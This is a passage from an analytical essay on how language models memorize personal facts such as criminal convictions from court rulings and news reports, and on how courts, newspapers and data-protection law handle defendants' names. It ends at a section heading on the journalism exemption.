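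The figure of nearly 100% at 16 copies also covers the court cases. Wei and colleagues planted only the opening sentences about each applicant (the person who brought the complaint), not the whole judgment. They then gave the model the text up to a personal detail, such as a date, and checked whether it could continue correctly. They did not run the name-only test on the court cases because the annotations don't show what each detail means, such as whether a date is a birthday or the date of an event. The court-case result therefore shows that models can memorize personal details from real legal prose, while the evidence that a name alone works much less well as a prompt comes from the invented biographies. They did not test whether the model linked a name to a crime in either set of texts.

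A single copy of a biography left little trace in the model, according to another measurement from the same experiment. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model's loss on a biography reveals that the biography was in the corpus. The score below is the chance that a planted biography has a lower loss than one the model never processed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

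| Copies of the biography | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This test gives the model the entire biography. If a model can barely distinguish a text it trained on once from one it never trained on, it is very unlikely to produce a fact from the first when given only a name. The table also shows an effect of model size, with the larger model reaching almost the same result at 16 copies as the smaller one does at 64.

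How well a model learns a fact about a person depends on the kind of fact as well as the number of copies in the training text. At high numbers of copies, and with only the name and nationality in the prompt, the models chose most facts from a list of candidates with almost perfect accuracy, but their accuracy for occupations stayed below 50%. E-mail addresses were unusually easy to extract. A criminal conviction could be as easy to learn as a birth date or as hard as an occupation, and we can't tell which from *Hubble*.

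### Corpus size, timing and rewording

When Wei and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the same number of copies had less effect on nearly every test. They call this dilution and recommend it as a protection alongside deduplication. For a person in Marrowby's position, dilution happens unintentionally, because developers enlarge their corpora for other reasons. But they also enlarge their models, which has the opposite effect.

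Timing had a stronger effect. Wei and colleagues trained more models with 1 billion parameters, in which the planted texts appeared during only one part of training. If the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. If they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same texts were spread over the whole run. A developer could therefore reduce memorization of names by scheduling all court text early. A developer who saves carefully edited prose, such as court rulings, for the end of training could accidentally increase it.

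*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* supports the finding on timing. It compares an open model called Comma with DFM Decoder, which other developers made by training Comma further on partly different data. DFM Decoder reproduced less of Comma's original training data than Comma did.

Forgetting of this kind may not be permanent. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that models can begin to output an e-mail address after later training on other text, mostly when the address shares character sequences with that text. No one has shown the same for convictions. Still, training on a text early protects the person named in it less reliably than replacing the name before training.

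The result on rewording matters most for news reports. Wei and colleagues used another language model to rewrite each copy of the biographies differently, then trained new models on the rewritten texts. Rewording lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 100% to 89% when the questioner supplied everything except one fact. But when the questioner supplied only the name, the model trained on rewritten biographies did better than the one trained on identical copies, at least when there were many copies.

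A likely explanation is that the model learns to predict a fact from whatever stays the same across copies. In identical copies, that includes the exact words before the fact, so the model needs the name less. When the wording changes every time, only the name and the other facts stay the same, so training has to strengthen the connection between them. The effect depended on model size, since the 1-billion-parameter model learned nothing from the rewritten biographies that it could write out when asked.

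This means deduplication protects Marrowby less. If 12 newspapers had each written their own report, the software would keep all 12, and separately written reports best teach a model to answer a question containing only her name.

### Facts that appear a few times

*Hubble* planted invented people in real web text. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) instead traced real facts through the English Wikipedia. They marked every mention they could find of a person, place or thing, including indirect ones such as "the team" or "his hometown". They then trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on that text and asked them factual questions.

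The best predictor of a correct answer was the number of passages that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, ahead of the number of passages about the subject alone and the number of people who had looked the subject up. For criminal justice text, the count that matters is therefore how many passages contain both the name and the offence. A pharmacist with a hundred articles about her charity work and one about a fine is not at much greater risk than Marrowby.

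The models mostly failed to learn rare facts. They correctly answered about 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions, because most of the questions concern rare facts. SmolLM-1.7B, a slightly larger model trained on vastly more text, reached only 73% and 14.9%. Within the *LMEnt* family, larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer facts.

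That last finding seems to conflict with *Hubble*, where the larger model needed fewer copies. Both results can hold if increasing a model's size first improves its ability to continue a familiar text and only later its ability to answer a new question about a rare fact. But Gottesman and colleagues stopped at 1 billion parameters and Wei and colleagues at 8 billion, so neither experiment shows what happens in the much larger models people use.

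Gottesman and colleagues also found that, among facts that appeared in more than ten passages, the models did somewhat better on those stated with both names written out rather than with a pronoun or description. This is a correlation, and it disappears for the rarest facts. If writing out the names does help models learn a fact, a newspaper article is worse for Marrowby than a ruling of the same length. The article gives her full name and the theft in its first sentence. A ruling may give her name at the top and then use "the appellant" for 20 pages, and a training pipeline may cut those pages into pieces, most of which would not contain her name.

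### What models know about people outside the headlines

Two studies measure existing models instead of training new ones. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, built a dataset called WikiMem to find out which facts about a given individual a model has stored. The method starts with a sentence such as "Tessa Marrowby's place of birth is …" and computes the loss for the true answer and for 100 false ones. A low loss alone proves little, because the model may find a big city likely for anyone, or may guess a country from the sound of the name. Staufer corrects for this by repeating the test with made-up names that look similar. With his settings, the score for each answer comes down to

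score = (average loss after similar-looking names) − (loss after the real name).

The model counts as having stored the fact if the true answer gets the highest score. Staufer tested 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, on 200 people who have entries in Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia. Half of the people were well known. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the true answer got the highest score 38.8% of the time for the well-known people and 22.4% of the time for the others.

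These figures are strict because they require the true answer to win in all 11 phrasings. If one successful phrasing is enough, the rate for the well-known group rises above 80%. The lenient count is arguably the right one for privacy, since someone who wants to know about Marrowby can ask more than once. But even the lesser-known people in WikiMem have a public profile that she lacks, so 22.4% is far too high an estimate for her.

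*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) comes closer to testing current models on ordinary people. It tests 36 models on the names of 4,685 people and things. Each model gets a name with a short description of the person's role and field, and is told to answer "unknown" if it does not recognize the name. A separate model then judges whether the answer contains at least one specific, correct fact that was not in the question and nobody could have guessed. A name's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that pass.

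| Group | Average share of models that recognize a member |
|---|---|
| Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates | over 95% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Listed authors of the GPT-5 system card | 9% |
| Silver and bronze medalists, China's 2009 informatics olympiad | 2–3% |
| Invented people | at most 2% |

The informatics medalists resemble Marrowby most. Their names are on a public list, each beside one fact, and most never became known for anything else. The models recognized them hardly more often than invented people. The system card's authors are more like the witnesses in a ruling, named among many others in a document about something else. Li and Shi conclude that the names models recognize are those attached to a distinctively named work, such as a software tool or a prize-winning paper.

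In countries that name criminal cases after the parties, citing a ruling can repeat the defendant's name. If Marrowby's appeal became the leading decision on theft by employees, every later judgment that relied on it would cite it under her surname. Applying findings about researchers and software to defendants is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a much-cited precedent puts its defendant at greater risk than an ordinary ruling does.

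Li and Shi also tested 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. The peak level of public attention explained far more of the models' recognition than its duration did. They suggest that most of the texts containing the name are written during the peak. A trial that fills the newspapers for three days may therefore create a stronger link between name and crime than one that gets a paragraph every month for years.

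NameRank probably understates what models have stored, because a model may answer "unknown" for a name even when further prompting could draw out some information. A question that gives a person's role as well as their name is slightly easier than one that gives only the name.

### Which questions bring a fact out

Most of the evidence suggests that models reproduce training data more readily when the prompt includes context. In *Hubble*, accuracy was near-perfect with context and poor without it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* reports that prompting with the opening of an original text drew out much more training data than ordinary prompts, which rarely produced any.

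WikiMem found the opposite. When Staufer put up to four true facts about the person before the question, scores fell in every model. He suspects that the extra facts make several answers plausible. The two results are consistent if the original wording helps, rather than the information in it. The prompts in *Hubble* repeated the training text word for word, while Staufer took his facts from a database and phrased them himself.

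An employer who pastes Marrowby's application into a chatbot supplies her name, her town and the pharmacy where she worked in 2014, but not the sentences of the newspaper article. If the model's ability to link her to the theft depends mainly on the article's wording, the application is much less likely to reveal it than *Hubble*'s success rates suggest. Anyone who could supply that wording would already have part of the article and know about the theft.

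The direction of the question may also matter. Wei and colleagues also planted chat logs under invented usernames and asked the models to match each username with a description of its owner that was never in the corpus. The models performed close to chance when they were given a username and had to choose among ten descriptions. When they were given a description instead, the best model picked the right one of ten usernames 34% of the time if the corpus held 64 copies of each chat. A model might therefore fail to say what Marrowby did but still name her when someone asks who stole from the pharmacy. It is unknown whether the same is true of news reports.

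A model can also output a stored fact when nobody asks about the person's past. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 celebrities. The models had to label each person's occupation, age and country from the text alone. Where a text contradicted what was publicly known about the celebrity, all three models followed the text. Where the text gave no occupation, one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for made-up names. This happened only with names that the model recognized.

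An employer's software that summarizes job applications could do something similar with a conviction, because applications usually don't mention convictions. This could happen to Marrowby only if the model recognized her name, and NameRank suggests that it usually would not.

### One ruling against twelve articles

*Hubble*'s results allow a rough estimate for Marrowby, assuming that only the number of copies relative to corpus size matters. FineWeb's original 15 trillion tokens can stand in for a modern corpus.

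| Text | Copies per trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| *Hubble*, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens | 160 |
| *Hubble*, 16 copies in 500 billion tokens | 32 |
| *Hubble*, 1 copy in 500 billion tokens | 2 |
| Marrowby's article, 12 copies in 15 trillion tokens | 0.8 |
| Marrowby's ruling, 1 copy in 15 trillion tokens | 0.07 |

Even the 12 articles are rarer than the single planted copies that had a barely detectable effect on *Hubble*'s larger model. On this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters would learn nothing usable from the ruling, and probably nothing usable from the articles either. Marrowby would need about 2,400 copies to match the conditions under which the court cases came close to 100%, and that figure applies only if the questioner supplies the original text.

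All of this is extrapolation, and some of it may be badly wrong. Wei and colleagues compared corpora that differ in size by a factor of five, but going from 500 billion to 15 trillion tokens is a factor of 30. The largest current models are much bigger than 8 billion parameters, and bigger models need fewer copies. Some developers go through the same text several times, as Gottesman and colleagues did with Wikipedia, which has much the same effect as adding copies. "Tessa Marrowby" is also an unusual name, so there are no texts about other people with the same name to interfere. Li and Shi cite earlier work in which unusual names helped models recognize researchers.

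The results for the informatics medalists, which come from current models with all of these features, agree with the estimate. A model that cannot search usually cannot identify someone whose name appears in a few public documents. The single ruling therefore poses a small risk. The 12 articles pose a larger one, though it is probably still small for any one defendant, and it would be greater if the newspapers had reworded the story.

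The risk from what a model stores in its weights is concentrated among people whose names appear beside an accusation in hundreds or thousands of texts. Some are notorious criminals whom anyone can look up anyway. Others are private people, such as a defendant whose trial was national news for a week before the jury acquitted him. Replacing names makes the most difference for these private people. A developer can find such cases by counting the passages that contain both a name and an offence, though a plain text search will miss passages that use a nickname or only a surname.

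These numbers also affect how good a name detector has to be. A detector that misses a name in one copy of an article will usually miss it in every identical copy, because the surrounding words are the same. If an article appears 12 times, a missed name will therefore tend to remain in all 12 copies, whereas a single remaining copy would be nearly harmless by *Hubble*'s measure. Removing duplicates before replacing names does not prevent the miss, but it leaves fewer copies containing the name.

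### The test that is missing

None of these studies measures whether a model links a name to a crime. WikiMem comes closest, because "convicted of" is among the 243 properties for which it has test sentences. But Staufer tested only five of these: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Testing convictions would take little work, but people whose convictions are in Wikidata are mostly notorious, so the results would provide little information about ordinary defendants.

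A better test would combine *Hubble*'s planted texts with WikiMem's scoring. It would also use an idea from Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, who measure what a model learned from a document by how its predictions change when that document is left out of training. The test could run as follows:

1. Invent several thousand people with names that do not occur in the corpus, and write a short ruling and a news report about each. Give every case a defendant, a victim and a witness, and let some of the defendants be acquitted.
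2. Assign the offence at random, so that nothing else about the person predicts it. Assign the number of copies at random too, from 0 to 256, and make some copies identical and others reworded.
3. Replace the names with labels in a third of the cases and with surrogate names in another third.
4. Train the model, then ask about each person with the name alone, with the name, town and job, and with the opening of the news report.
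5. Score the true offence against other offences, correct for similar-looking names, and compare with the people whose texts had 0 copies. Have the model write free answers as well.

The free-form answers would show whether the model attributes the crime to the witness instead of the defendant, and whether it reproduces the charge but omits the acquittal. No existing study separates these errors, which are worse for the people concerned than a correct answer.

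The groups have to be large because the effect of one copy is small. With ten possible offences, random guessing is right 10% of the time. With 1,000 people in a group, chance alone moves that figure by about one percentage point, so a true rise to 13% would be detectable. The experiment would also need several corpus sizes, to replace the assumption behind the estimate for Marrowby with a measured curve.

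None of this is expensive for a large laboratory. Wei and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in about 35 hours on 32 graphics processors, and one with 8 billion parameters in about five days on 64 processors.

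## Whose names courts and newspapers protect

A developer who wants to replace names in criminal justice text has to decide whose names to replace. Courts and newspapers have made this decision for decades, and a developer could copy one of their rules, but the rules differ. An American federal court would publish Tessa Marrowby's full name, while a German court would hide it.

| Court system | Whom it hides | Whom it names | Who does the work |
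|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Minors | Nearly all adults | Whoever files the document |
| Canada | Young offenders, people under a publication ban | Most adults | Courts and legal publishers |
| Sweden | People covered by a secrecy rule | Most adults | Court staff |
| Germany | Nearly everyone in the case | Sometimes the judges | Court staff |
| Switzerland | Parties and other private people | Judges | Court staff, with software |
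| France | Parties and third parties | Judges and clerks, unless this endangers them | Court staff, with software |
| EU Court of Justice | Private individuals in cases that national courts refer | Companies, judges, lawyers | Court staff |

### Courts that name adults

Federal criminal courts in the United States follow *Rule 49.1. Privacy Protection For Filings Made with the Court*. Filings must shorten personal details to a minor's initials, the year of a person's birth, the city and state of a home address, and the last four digits of a social-security, taxpayer or bank account number. Adults' names stay in unless a judge orders otherwise. The rule exempts arrest warrants, search warrants and charging documents, the papers most likely to contain an accusation that later fails.

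The person who files a court document has to redact it, which saves court staff time but leads to mistakes. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, checked 4.7 million filings from 37 randomly chosen days in 2022. It found complete social-security or taxpayer numbers for 8,300 people in 4,524 documents, or about one in 1,000, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judiciary Moves to Bolster Privacy Protections in Federal Court Filings* (2026). Most of the social-security numbers that should have been redacted were in attachments and exhibits, according to Mosman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules* (2026). These numbers have a fixed format that makes them easier to spot than names, so people redacting names would probably miss more.

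Mosman's committee also wants to replace minors' initials with pseudonyms. The Justice Department had warned that people who exploit children sometimes follow federal filings to identify the victims. Two lawyers' associations asked for the pseudonyms to be gender-neutral, because knowing a child's gender and the names of the adults around the child makes the child easier to identify. The committee decided to encourage gender-neutral pseudonyms but not require them, since proving some offences requires evidence that reveals the child's gender. In June 2026 the judiciary's main rules committee voted to put the change out for public comment.

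A pipeline that turned Tessa Marrowby into "T.M." would therefore use a method that American rule-makers no longer trust for children. Allard, Béziaud and Gambs (2020), in *Online publication of court records*, add that the initials of several people in one case are much more distinctive than one person's, especially if the reader knows how they are related. Labels such as "Defendant A" don't have this weakness.

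Canadian courts also name most adults, but they always keep youth records confidential, and judges can ban the publication of a name. Where such a restriction applies in Quebec, editors remove not only the protected person's name but also details about relatives, teachers, neighbors, employers and coworkers, according to Allard and colleagues. They also hide the accused's identity if it would reveal the protected person's, as when a father has abused his daughter. A pipeline with a separate rule for each role would miss this because it would treat the father only as a defendant. The work is still partly manual, which makes it very expensive, and some errors remain.

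Swedish judgments are public, except for details covered by a secrecy rule, such as the identity of many victims of sexual offences. Companies request the judgments from the courts, index them and sell searches by name. The best-known service, Lexbase, opened in 2014. A customer can look up a neighbor's convictions without knowing which court to ask, so the practical obscurity that protected Marrowby is gone. The courts spend little on hiding names, and the people in the databases lose privacy as a result. These databases are the closest existing equivalent to a model that has learned every conviction in a country, though whether European data protection law allows them is a separate question.

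### Courts that hide private people

Most courts in the European Union distinguish between private people and professionals. In *Automated Anonymization of Court Decisions*, Terzidou (2023) found that these courts often remove the details of parties and witnesses, unless they are public figures, and keep the names of judges, prosecutors, clerks and lawyers. Luxembourg has built a similar rule into its software, JUANO, which replaces the names of defendants, witnesses and victims but not those of judges, prosecutors and clerks. A court clerk uploads the ruling and checks the software's suggestions.

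JUANO does almost exactly what a training pipeline would have to do, so the problems with such software are relevant here. Austria's Federal Computing Center warns that a program may fail to recognize a person's role and so mask the judge's name. Terzidou adds that a program may treat someone's full name, reversed name and initials as different people, and give each a different replacement. A court clerk can correct both mistakes, but nobody can do so throughout a corpus of trillions of tokens.

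The Court of Justice of the European Union answers questions of EU law that national courts refer to it, some of them from criminal trials. For cases referred since 1 July 2018, it has replaced the names of individuals with initials and removed other details that might identify them. Companies keep their names, and the Court can make exceptions. Lawyers refer to cases by name, and dozens of cases known only by initials are hard to tell apart. Since January 2023 the Court has therefore given these cases fictitious names, which a program makes by combining syllables at random, though it still uses initials for the people in the text.

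The Court's program is designed to avoid existing names. A pipeline could do the same, so that the surrogate name for Marrowby doesn't belong to a real Hannah Corvill, but names made of random syllables look less like the names in ordinary prose.

France decided in 2016 to put its court rulings online as open data, which anyone may download and reuse. The names of parties and third parties must be removed before publication. The names of judges and clerks remain unless publishing them would threaten their safety or privacy. The Court of Cassation, the highest ordinary court, uses software to mark the names, and staff check the results.

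French law also makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to evaluate, compare or predict their decisions. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tested such predictions on 18,937 pseudonymized rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. The best model trained on a single judge's past rulings reached an F1 score of 92.85% (F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect). A model trained on many judges' rulings reached 82.63%, although it had 20 to 100 times as many examples. Part of the gap may come from judges who are easy to predict because they nearly always decide the same way. But if the outcome does depend on the judge, the public has a good reason to want judges' names, and some judges have a reason to want them hidden.

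Developers have the least reason to replace judges' names, because judges sign rulings as public officials and readers are unlikely to mistake the judge for the defendant in a well-written ruling. As with a reporter's byline, a model might still make that mistake if the judge's name is the only one left in the text, so giving the defendant a surrogate name is safer than leaving a blank.

Swiss courts publish many rulings but hide the names of private people. According to a 2022 survey reported by Chodup in *Publikation von Gerichtsurteilen im Spannungsfeld zwischen Transparenz und Geheimhaltungsinteressen*, the federal courts put all their essential rulings online, and all of these courts except the patent court anonymize them. Erbguth (2024), in *Anonymisierungsfragen aus der Sicht der Anwender*, describes entscheidsuche.ch, which collects Swiss rulings from the websites of courts and cantons.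 More than 99% of its rulings were already anonymized when they were copied, so a pipeline would have few private names left to replace. Anonymizing rulings takes court staff more time than they would like, according to Bieri (2021), a guide for the people who do this work.

### Does hiding names stop courts from publishing?

Critics of strict anonymization usually point to Germany, where they say courts publish only about 1% of their rulings, partly for fear of anonymizing them badly. If they are right, a strict rule about names could keep most rulings from the public and from any model trained on court text.

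The figure of 1% is roughly right, but estimates vary. The legal scholar Hamann collected shares of 0.25% for 1971, 0.24% for 1987, 0.34% for 2000 and 0.53% for 2017. Adrian and Evert (2022) and Keuchen's *Veröffentlichung von (automatisch) anonymisierten Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2025) both give about 2.3%. A few years of growth can't explain the difference, so the higher estimate is probably based on more databases or fewer kinds of decision. A report on the website of LDA Brandenburg (2026), a state authority for data protection and freedom of information, puts the share in the low single digits, especially for courts of first instance.

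The evidence suggests that courts leave rulings unpublished more because of expense than fear. German courts must publish rulings but must also protect everyone involved, which Adrian and Evert take to include experts, lawyers and even judges. They describe manual anonymization as laborious, and slides from Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (2026) describe it as too expensive. According to the report from LDA Brandenburg, the effort of anonymizing and preparing the text is probably one reason among several, and nobody has settled which rulings deserve publication. Fear and expense are hard to separate, though, because a court that worries about someone recognizing a party will spend more time on each ruling.

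Hamann's older figures suggest that anonymization doesn't fully explain why German courts publish so few rulings. In 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court recognized a right to control information about oneself, which gave courts a stronger reason to hide names. But the share of rulings published was almost the same in 1987 as in 1971, and it has risen since. Swiss federal courts also hide names and publish all their essential rulings, although they have far fewer cases. Allard and colleagues report that French courts handed down 3.9 million decisions a year and made fewer than 15,000 accessible, or about 0.4%. They blame much of the problem on the cost of redaction. Hiding names by hand probably does reduce publication, but German courts would probably still leave most rulings unpublished if they could print every name.

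Better software may change this. The state of Hesse is developing an anonymization program called JANO, which began as an idea at the Hanau regional court in 2023, according to the state's *Präsentation des Projektes JANO* (2026).

A German court that can't afford to anonymize a ruling properly doesn't publish it. A developer, by contrast, already has the text and can either replace most of the names cheaply or leave them all in, so even imperfect replacement is an improvement for the people in the text. Documents would be lost, as they are in Germany, only if the developer applied the German standard, under which identifying someone must take an unreasonable amount of time and money, and dropped every document that might not meet it.

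The low share affects what a corpus contains. Published German rulings come mostly from higher courts, which deal mainly with points of law. According to slides from Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg, first-instance rulings would be the most useful for legal software because they discuss the facts of a case. German criminal names in a corpus therefore come mainly from newspapers, and a pipeline that processes only court text will miss most of them.

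### What newspapers do

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, announced in June 2021 that it would no longer name suspects in short reports of minor crimes if it didn't expect to cover the case beyond the arrest. The AP rarely reports how such cases end, so a suspect's name stays online next to the charge even if prosecutors drop it. The agency also stopped publishing stories that were mainly about an embarrassing police photograph. It still names people in reports of serious crimes.

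The AP rule matters for language models because many newspapers and broadcasters republish the agency's reports. One AP decision can keep a name out of hundreds of pages, and the number of copies strongly affects what a model learns. A pipeline could apply the same test to other publishers' articles by replacing the suspect's name in any report of an arrest for a minor offence unless the corpus also contains the outcome. Finding the outcomes would be difficult, whereas replacing the name in every short report of such an arrest would be easier and do little harm.

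Some newspapers also review old stories. The news site cleveland.com began considering requests to remove names from reports of minor crimes in 2018, and *The Boston Globe* started a similar program, Fresh Start, in 2021. For each request, editors weigh how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether the person holds a public position. They may add the outcome, remove the name or keep the story out of search results. Reviewing requests takes editors' time and helps only people who know they can ask. Few people apply even for expungement, which offers much more.

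If Marrowby's newspaper removed her name, the older version of the page would still be in Common Crawl. A developer can respect the editors' decision with little effort by using only the newest copy of each page. Copies of the article on other websites would still include her name unless the pipeline detected and changed them too.

German newspapers decide whether to name someone before publication. The Press Code of the German Press Council, a voluntary body that can reprimand its members, allows a newspaper to identify a suspect or offender only if the public's legitimate interest outweighs the person's interest in privacy. This can be the case when the crime is exceptionally serious or is connected to the person's office. The code is stricter about victims, whose identity it treats as generally irrelevant to understanding the event. A newspaper may name a victim only if the victim or the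 family agrees or the victim is a public figure.

American newspapers routinely name murder victims, so an AP-style rule would keep their names, while the German code would withhold them by default. Developers preparing training data can't ask each family for consent. The German default seems better for a corpus, because a model can usually learn what happened without the victim's name, even though a reader may want to know it. Exceptions include victims whose relatives have campaigned for a law in the victim's name.

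German reporters often write a first name and an initial, so an article might call Tessa Marrowby "Tessa M., a 23-year-old pharmacy assistant". People who know her may still recognize her. The most important case for a model's answers is a stranger typing her full name into a chatbot, and that person probably won't reach the article.

### The Pile of Law proposal

Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that developers should take their filtering rules from the law instead of inventing new ones. Judges, legislators and officials have publicly weighed privacy against openness for a long time, and a developer's improvised filter has had no such scrutiny. Henderson and colleagues see the legal rules as a minimum and don't argue that they are ideal.

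In their comparison of the United States, Germany, Canada and China, virtually every jurisdiction protects the identity of minors, and none normally allows the publication of bank account numbers, identity numbers or full dates of birth. American, Canadian and Chinese courts name adult parties in ordinary cases, but German courts don't. American federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record, whereas Germany automatically seals nearly all criminal records after a set period.

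From this they derive a rule with three layers:

1. Use the American court rules as a floor, since these lean furthest towards openness.
2. Always remove the names of minors, along with dates of birth and account and identity numbers.
3. Go further where the context makes a name harmful.

American courts generally let people who say they were sexually assaulted use a pseudonym. Agencies keep asylum and disability applications from public view, and decisions on veterans' benefits are published without the veterans' names. Context can also be a reason to keep a name. About 26% of decisions from a federal appeals board for injured workers name a doctor, compared with 0.36% of decisions on veterans' benefits. Henderson and colleagues connect this difference to fraud by doctors, which is more common in workers' compensation and gives the public more reason to know who the doctors are. They also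 trained software to imitate some of these decisions about naming, and suggest removal requests as a stopgap.

Adopting even the American minimum would improve a typical open corpus. FineWeb, for example, masks e-mail and IP addresses but not children's names. Minors can be hard to recognize, though. A news report may give a child's age once and then use only the name, and a 15-year-old victim may be 40 by the time a developer trains the model. American courts often issue special orders to extend protection after a child grows up, and a pipeline should likewise go by the person's age at the time of the events.

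But the first two layers do not protect Marrowby, who was 23. The third might, but American practice gives little reason to hide the name of an adult convicted of theft. Henderson and colleagues recognize that removing all names would go beyond American law and match German law instead, and they advise developers to start from the jurisdiction whose values they share. The proposal therefore leaves the main decision about adult defendants' names to the developer.

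### Publishing a document and answering a question

A rule written for documents may not suit a chatbot. A court that prints a defendant's name is reporting its own work, and anyone who opens the ruling also gets the evidence, the defence and the verdict. Someone who types "Tessa Marrowby" into a chatbot may get a single sentence about theft, without that context.

Courts that publish names have also relied on limits to access. Allard and colleagues give examples from several legal databases, including download quotas, compulsory registration and tests to block automated access. Erbguth reports that general search engines mostly don't find Swiss rulings, even though these are already anonymized. A developer who follows a court's naming rule but ignores its limits on access gives people less protection than the court does.

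Allard and colleagues would completely separate reading rulings from processing them in bulk. People could read individual rulings, with ordinary redaction and a limit on how many they open. Companies that want to process thousands would get only statistics or other processed data, with enough random noise added to hide whether any one person's case was included. Few developers would accept this, because they couldn't train a language model on the rulings as prose. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Gray and van Eechoud (2015) reach a milder conclusion in *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles*. They think public bodies should decide about access and reuse separately, and that releasing personal information for unrestricted reuse is generally inappropriate.

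One reply is that American law can restrict information even when it is already public. Henderson and colleagues point out that federal courts keep full birth dates out of filings even if the dates are public elsewhere, and conclude that text from open web pages may need cleaning too. Another reply is that models usually don't learn a name from a single ruling, so such a name is probably harder to get from a model than from a courthouse.

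The second reply works for Marrowby's ruling but not for a name that appears in hundreds of news reports. It also depends on today's models not retaining rare facts, which no developer guarantees. The objection therefore shows that American practice shouldn't be the standard for adults' names. It doesn't weaken the rules on children's names and account numbers, since revealing them is no more justified in a chatbot's answer than in a court record.

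### One corpus, many legal systems

A training corpus contains text from many countries, each with its own rules on naming people in court cases. Henderson and colleagues argue that each document already follows the rules of the place that produced it, and they accept that an American criminal case will contain names that a German court would have hidden. This approach works for a dataset in which every document has a known source and stays separate.

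It works less well for a trained model, because all the documents affect the same weights. Suppose Marrowby's trial had taken place in Munich. The German ruling would call her "the defendant", and the local newspaper would call her "Tessa M.", but an English-language website might print her full name. A model could learn the name from the website and use it when a German employer asks about her in German, even though the court and the newspaper had both withheld her surname.

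The origin of a web page is also hard to establish. An American site may report on a Swedish trial, and a copied article may no longer name its original publisher. Even if the pipeline could label every page's origin, the developer would still have to choose whether to follow the rules of the trial's country, the publisher's or the future user's.

A developer could instead apply one strict rule for private people everywhere. This rarely conflicts with an open-court system, because anyone who needs the name can still find it in the court's own copy. Some courts, such as British Columbia's, ask those who reproduce their rulings for "due diligence in ensuring the accuracy and currency" of the copies, and Henderson and colleagues gave this as a reason for not redacting further. But a training corpus can't stay current, since a court may seal a case or ban publication of a name after the text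 is collected. If the developer has already replaced the name, the corpus at least won't reveal it. The developer should record that it has altered the text, so that nobody mistakes the corpus for an official collection.

Common European court practice, which hides the names of private people but keeps those of officials and public figures, seems the most suitable rule for a mixed corpus. It protects Marrowby without removing the minister the public needs to know about. It is also the hardest rule to automate, because software has to recognize roles and decide who is a public figure. When the software is unsure, it should hide the name, because leaving in a witness's name may expose someone who never chose to be in the case, while masking a judge by mistake deprives a model of only one fact about a public official.

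In the table below, the murder victim is an adult and a private person, and a court convicted the minister of taking bribes in office.

| Rule for the pipeline | Tessa Marrowby | Murder victim | Convicted minister | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American floor: hide minors only | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| AP-style rule: also hide suspects in minor cases | Hidden | Named | Named | Named |
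| Common European court practice: hide private people | Hidden | Hidden | Named | Named |
| Hide every name | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

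## What the law asks of a developer

Court rules and press codes apply to people who publish a ruling or an article, while a developer who copies the text for training is subject to other laws. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what anyone may do with information about another person's convictions, even if a court has published it. In the United States, the Constitution protects people who truthfully repeat what a court has published.

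### Convictions under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, which is any information relating to a person who is or could be identified. Processing includes collecting, storing, altering, using and erasing that data. Nolte, Finck and Meding point out in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) that data does not stop being personal when somebody makes it public, and that the regulation can also apply to researchers outside the EU. A developer who downloads Tessa Marrowby's appeal ruling is therefore processing her personal data, and so is one who replaces her name in it.

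All processing needs a legal basis under Article 6. Developers can't ask everyone on the web for consent, so they often rely on "legitimate interest". To do so, they must pass a three-step test: they must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* mentions this test in its summary of regulators' views.

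Article 10 adds a condition for data about criminal convictions and offences. It allows processing only "under the control of official authority" or where EU or national law authorizes it and provides appropriate safeguards. A private developer is not under official control, so on the wording of Article 10 it needs not only a legitimate interest but also a law that permits this use of conviction data, and the laws of the 27 member states differ.

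It is unsettled how strictly the restriction on conviction data applies to a company that copies much of the web. The closest precedent is *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the restriction applies to a search engine, but only within its responsibilities and capabilities. In practice, this means it applies only when someone asks the search engine to remove a link. A developer could argue that it too should only have to act on request. That argument is weaker for a language model, because a search engine can drop a link within minutes, whereas a developer can't easily remove a fact from a trained model. The Court also held in the same case that reports of an investigation or trial count as data about offences even if the defendant turns out not to have committed the crime.

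### The journalism exemption and the Lexbase case

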